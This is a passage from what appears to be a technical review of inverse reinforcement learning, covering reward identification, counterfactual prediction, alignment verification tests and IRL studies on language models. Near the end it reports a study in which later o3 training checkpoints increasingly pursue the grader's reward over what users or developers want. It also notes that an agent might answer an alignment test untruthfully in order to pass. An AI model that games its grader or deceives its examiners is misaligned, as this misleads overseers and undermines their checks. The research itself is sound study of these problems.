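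Villin and colleagues split the loss in a new environment into a part that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and a part that doesn't. The second part comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the training environments reveals. They measured the largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, after 100 demonstrations. The table gives these losses multiplied by 100, for training environments that differed from one another to a similar degree and for ones that differed unevenly.

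| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a reward, choosing informative environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Infer a reward, taking environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infer a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy the agent's behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Copying the agent's old behaviour did better than inferring its reward when there was only one training environment. Here, the inferred reward transferred better than a copied policy only when the observer had seen a wide enough variety of training environments, although better transfer is the usual argument for inferring a reward.

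Some applications provide that variety naturally. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 project by Barnes and colleagues, who inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The trips had many different starting points and destinations, so the data covered many decision problems, and the researchers could use a map to work out where each turn leads. Recommendations based on the inferred reward improved route quality by 16–24%.

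### Predictions that don't need the true reward

Economists often want to predict the effect of a particular policy, such as a tax, and don't need to know what people would do in every environment. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, ask when all the rewards that fit the behaviour give the same prediction. In the standard version of their model, agents behave exactly like entropy-regularised agents.

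Let $f_a$ be the column of rewards for action $a$ in each state, and pick some action $J$ as a reference. The behaviour then determines every other action's rewards from those of $J$:

$$f_a \;=\; A_a f_J + b_a, \qquad A_a = (I-\gamma P_a)(I-\gamma P_J)^{-1}.$$

The observer can calculate $A_a$ from the transition probabilities, and $b_a$ from those probabilities and the action frequencies. Only $f_J$ is unknown, so the behaviour determines a prediction exactly when the prediction is the same for every possible $f_J$.

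Suppose a policy changes each $f_a$ to $H_a f_a + g_a$, where the matrix $H_a$ and the amounts $g_a$ are known, and perhaps also changes the transition probabilities, so that $A_a$ becomes $\tilde A_a$. The condition is then

$$H_a A_a = \tilde A_a H_J \qquad \text{for every action } a.$$

The added amounts $g_a$ don't appear in it. The observer can therefore predict the effect of any payment whose size is known in advance. If only the transition probabilities change, the condition becomes $A_a = \tilde A_a$, which rarely holds. The same approach gives results for other kinds of change:

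| Change | Does the old behaviour determine the new? |
|---|---|
| Add known amounts to the rewards | yes |
| Multiply all rewards by the same number | yes |
| Remove an action | yes, if the other actions lead where they did before |
| Change some rewards by a percentage | generally no |
| Give one group of agents another group's rewards | generally no |
| Add an action | only if its rewards and effects combine those of existing actions in a suitable way |
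| Change where actions lead | generally no |

For example, an observer can predict how firms would respond to a fixed-sum subsidy for entering a market, but generally not how they would respond to one that covers 10% of their entry costs, because their behaviour doesn't reveal what those costs are.

Predictions hold in the favourable cases because, for a noisy agent, all the rewards that fit differ only by potential shaping. Shaping doesn't affect behaviour as long as actions lead where they did before, and removing actions or adding rewards doesn't change that.

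The noisy corridor agent from earlier shows the difference. In cell 2 it went left, stayed and went right with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and we can again set $\lambda = 1$. One reward that explains its behaviour depends only on the cell. Another is the logarithm of the probability of each action, which makes the agent repeat its old frequencies everywhere. Suppose someone either disables the "right" action in cell 2 or leaves it available and builds a wall beyond it. The two rewards then predict the following in cell 2:

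| Change | Reward used | left | stay | right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" disabled | state-only | 55% | 45% | – |
| "Right" disabled | log-probabilities | 55% | 45% | – |
| Wall | state-only | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Wall | log-probabilities | 14% | 29% | 57% |

With "right" disabled, the agent goes left more often than it stays, although cell 2 has the higher reward, because cell 1 still offers three actions and the agent's objective favours variety. The observer can predict the effect of disabling an action, but predicting the effect of blocking it with a wall requires knowing whether the agent was rewarded for pressing "right" or for reaching cell 3.

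Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use log-probabilities as a stand-in for the reward. In the original environment, these log-probabilities give the correct difference in return between any two policies. For example, the corridor agent's return in log-probabilities is −8.62 if it walks from cell 1 to cell 3 and stays there, and −13.86 if it stays in cell 1. The state-only reward gives the same difference, 5.24. Van der Laan and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for such comparisons and for the value an agent could get from a restricted set of actions, without assuming a particular formula for the reward.

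Kalouptsidi and colleagues use data on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops, to show what can go wrong. An earlier model of the owners' rewards assumed that some unknown costs of switching between land uses were zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated these costs from land prices instead, and rejected that assumption. Both models predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, which the observed behaviour determines. But they predicted changes in opposite directions for a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax would cause.

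Economists often set an unknown reward to zero to get a unique answer. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous", since a model can match all the observed choices and still give wrong predictions. But a justified restriction can make more predictions possible. For instance, Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that an observer who knows how market conditions enter the reward can predict the response to more volatile demand, even though the added volatility changes the transition probabilities.

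Observed behaviour may restrict a prediction to a range even when it doesn't determine an exact value. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues calculate the highest and lowest values of a quantity, such as average welfare, across all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Mild assumptions about the rewards then narrow the range.

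These results depend on the agent's noise. If the corridor agent is exactly optimal, disabling "right" in cell 2 makes it stay in that cell under the reward $(0, 0.5, 1)$ and go back to cell 1 under $(0.5, 0, 1)$. The observer can safely predict the agent's behaviour only when the removed actions are ones it never takes, because its policy then remains optimal.

### Testing an agent against a known reward

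The observer's task is easier if they already know which reward they want the agent to have and only need to check that the agent's own reward leads to acceptable behaviour. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Value Alignment Verification* and compare it to a driving test, which should be short but still reliable.

An agent can be defined as aligned in an environment if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the human's. When rewards are weighted sums of known features, the aligned weights satisfy a set of strict linear inequalities like those of Ng and Russell. Many of these inequalities are usually redundant. A linear program can remove them, and the rest can serve as test questions.

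For a human with the reward $(0, 0.5, 1)$, the corridor's inequalities reduce to $R_2 < R_3$ and $R_1 < 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$. The examiner therefore needs only two questions:

- Starting in cell 2, do you prefer going to cell 3 and staying there to staying in cell 2?
- Starting in cell 1, do you prefer going to cell 3 and staying there to staying in cell 1?

An agent that clearly prefers cell 3 in both cases is certain to behave acceptably in this corridor. An agent with a constant reward fails because it has no preference. If the examiner could only watch it act, the constant-reward agent might pass by walking right by default.

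The certificate applies only to the environment the examiner designed the test for. An agent with the reward $(0.5, 0, 1)$ also passes, but it does the wrong thing when someone adds the wall. Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments. Amin and Singh's lotteries illustrate why so few can be enough. An observer needed seven lotteries to find $R_2$ to within about 0.01, but the examiner can check that it is close to 0.5 with only two. One gives a 45% chance of cell 3 and the other a 55% chance, and both give cell 1 otherwise. An agent that refuses the first and takes the second, with a clear preference both times, must value cell 2 at between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale where cell 1 is 0 and cell 3 is 1. The examiner could test every intermediate state in the same two environments.

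The exact test assumes that the agent acts optimally for its reward, that the examiner knows the relevant features and the environment, and that the agent answers truthfully. The last assumption is the hardest to defend when the agent could gain something by passing.

### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows where its actions lead. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) drop this assumption in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume only that the agent's choices follow from some internal model of the world, which the observer has to infer from behaviour. They then derive bounds on what the agent could do in an environment where nobody has observed it. These bounds are a theoretical limit on what can be predicted from behaviour alone.

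Suppose the observer knows that the corridor agent's reward is $(0, 0.5, 1)$ and has only seen the agent stay in cell 3. The reward in cell 3 then drops to 0.2, and the agent knows this. If the agent believes that going left leads to cell 2, it should leave, because leaving is worth 4.7 and staying is worth 2. But if it believes that a step left has more than a 60% chance of trapping it in cell 1, it should stay. Before the drop, staying was optimal whatever the agent believed about this risk, so the observer can't infer that belief from its past behaviour and can't predict what it will do, even with perfect knowledge of the reward.

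The agent's choices also provide far fewer numbers than it could take to describe its beliefs. In the corridor, a noisy agent's action frequencies provide six independent numbers, while its beliefs about where nine state-action pairs lead could involve eighteen. Economists usually assume that beliefs match the real probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. Researchers can sometimes do the reverse and infer beliefs from a known reward. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that treats winning the game as the server's reward and infers servers' beliefs about their chances from where they aim.

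### Experiments on language models

A language model that answers a single prompt easily meets some of the theory's assumptions. The state is the text so far and each action adds a piece of text, so the observer knows exactly which state each action leads to. If the model talks to users or operates software, the observer no longer knows this.

Optimality is more doubtful. Developers often train a model to maximise a reward $r$ minus $\lambda$ times a measure of how far it has moved from the starting model. If the training reached the optimum, the probabilities of a completion $y$ to a prompt $x$ under the trained model $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_0$ would satisfy

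$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} \;=\; r(x,y) - c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is unknown and depends only on the prompt. The observer could then compare the rewards of two completions of the same prompt, but not those of completions of different prompts. An observer who ignored the starting model would mistake its habits for goals. In practice, training stops before the optimum, so the formula holds only approximately.

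Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (*Insights from the Inverse*, 2024) applied IRL to language models of several sizes trained to be less toxic. The recovered rewards predicted human preferences with up to 80.4% accuracy. New models trained on these rewards did as well as or better than the originals on toxicity tests. The original training reward was fixed and known, so the researchers could check their results against it. They also found that different rewards could explain the same model's behaviour, as the theory predicts.

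In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou and colleagues showed that their distribution over rewards narrowed as they added evidence in several rounds. They also used the remaining uncertainty to flag prompts unlike the training data, where the inferred reward might be unreliable. Finally, they trained a model on the inferred reward, which reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original reward.

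Retraining is a demanding test, because the new model will exploit errors in the reward if it can. But both studies used the inferred reward for the same task, with similar prompts. Each new prompt is a new state, and constraints from old prompts don't restrict its reward unless the reward depends on features the prompts share. How well the reward predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts therefore depends on whether the observer chose the right features. A narrow distribution over rewards doesn't show that the features are right, because it describes uncertainty only among the rewards the method can represent.

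Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, created situations in which two candidate goals lead to different behaviour. A model whose goal is to satisfy its users and one whose goal is a high score from its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behaviour and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions more often chose the behaviour the grader rewarded.

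This is a form of environment design in which the experimenter changes what the model believes instead of where its actions lead. The model doesn't have to be optimal, because a shift in how often it chooses each side is informative even if it makes mistakes. Its goals can also change during training, since the comparison between versions is meant to detect such a change. The method does assume that every version accepts the new beliefs to the same degree. If later versions were better at learning what the grader rewards, or at acting on it, they could choose the grader's side more often without giving more weight to their score.
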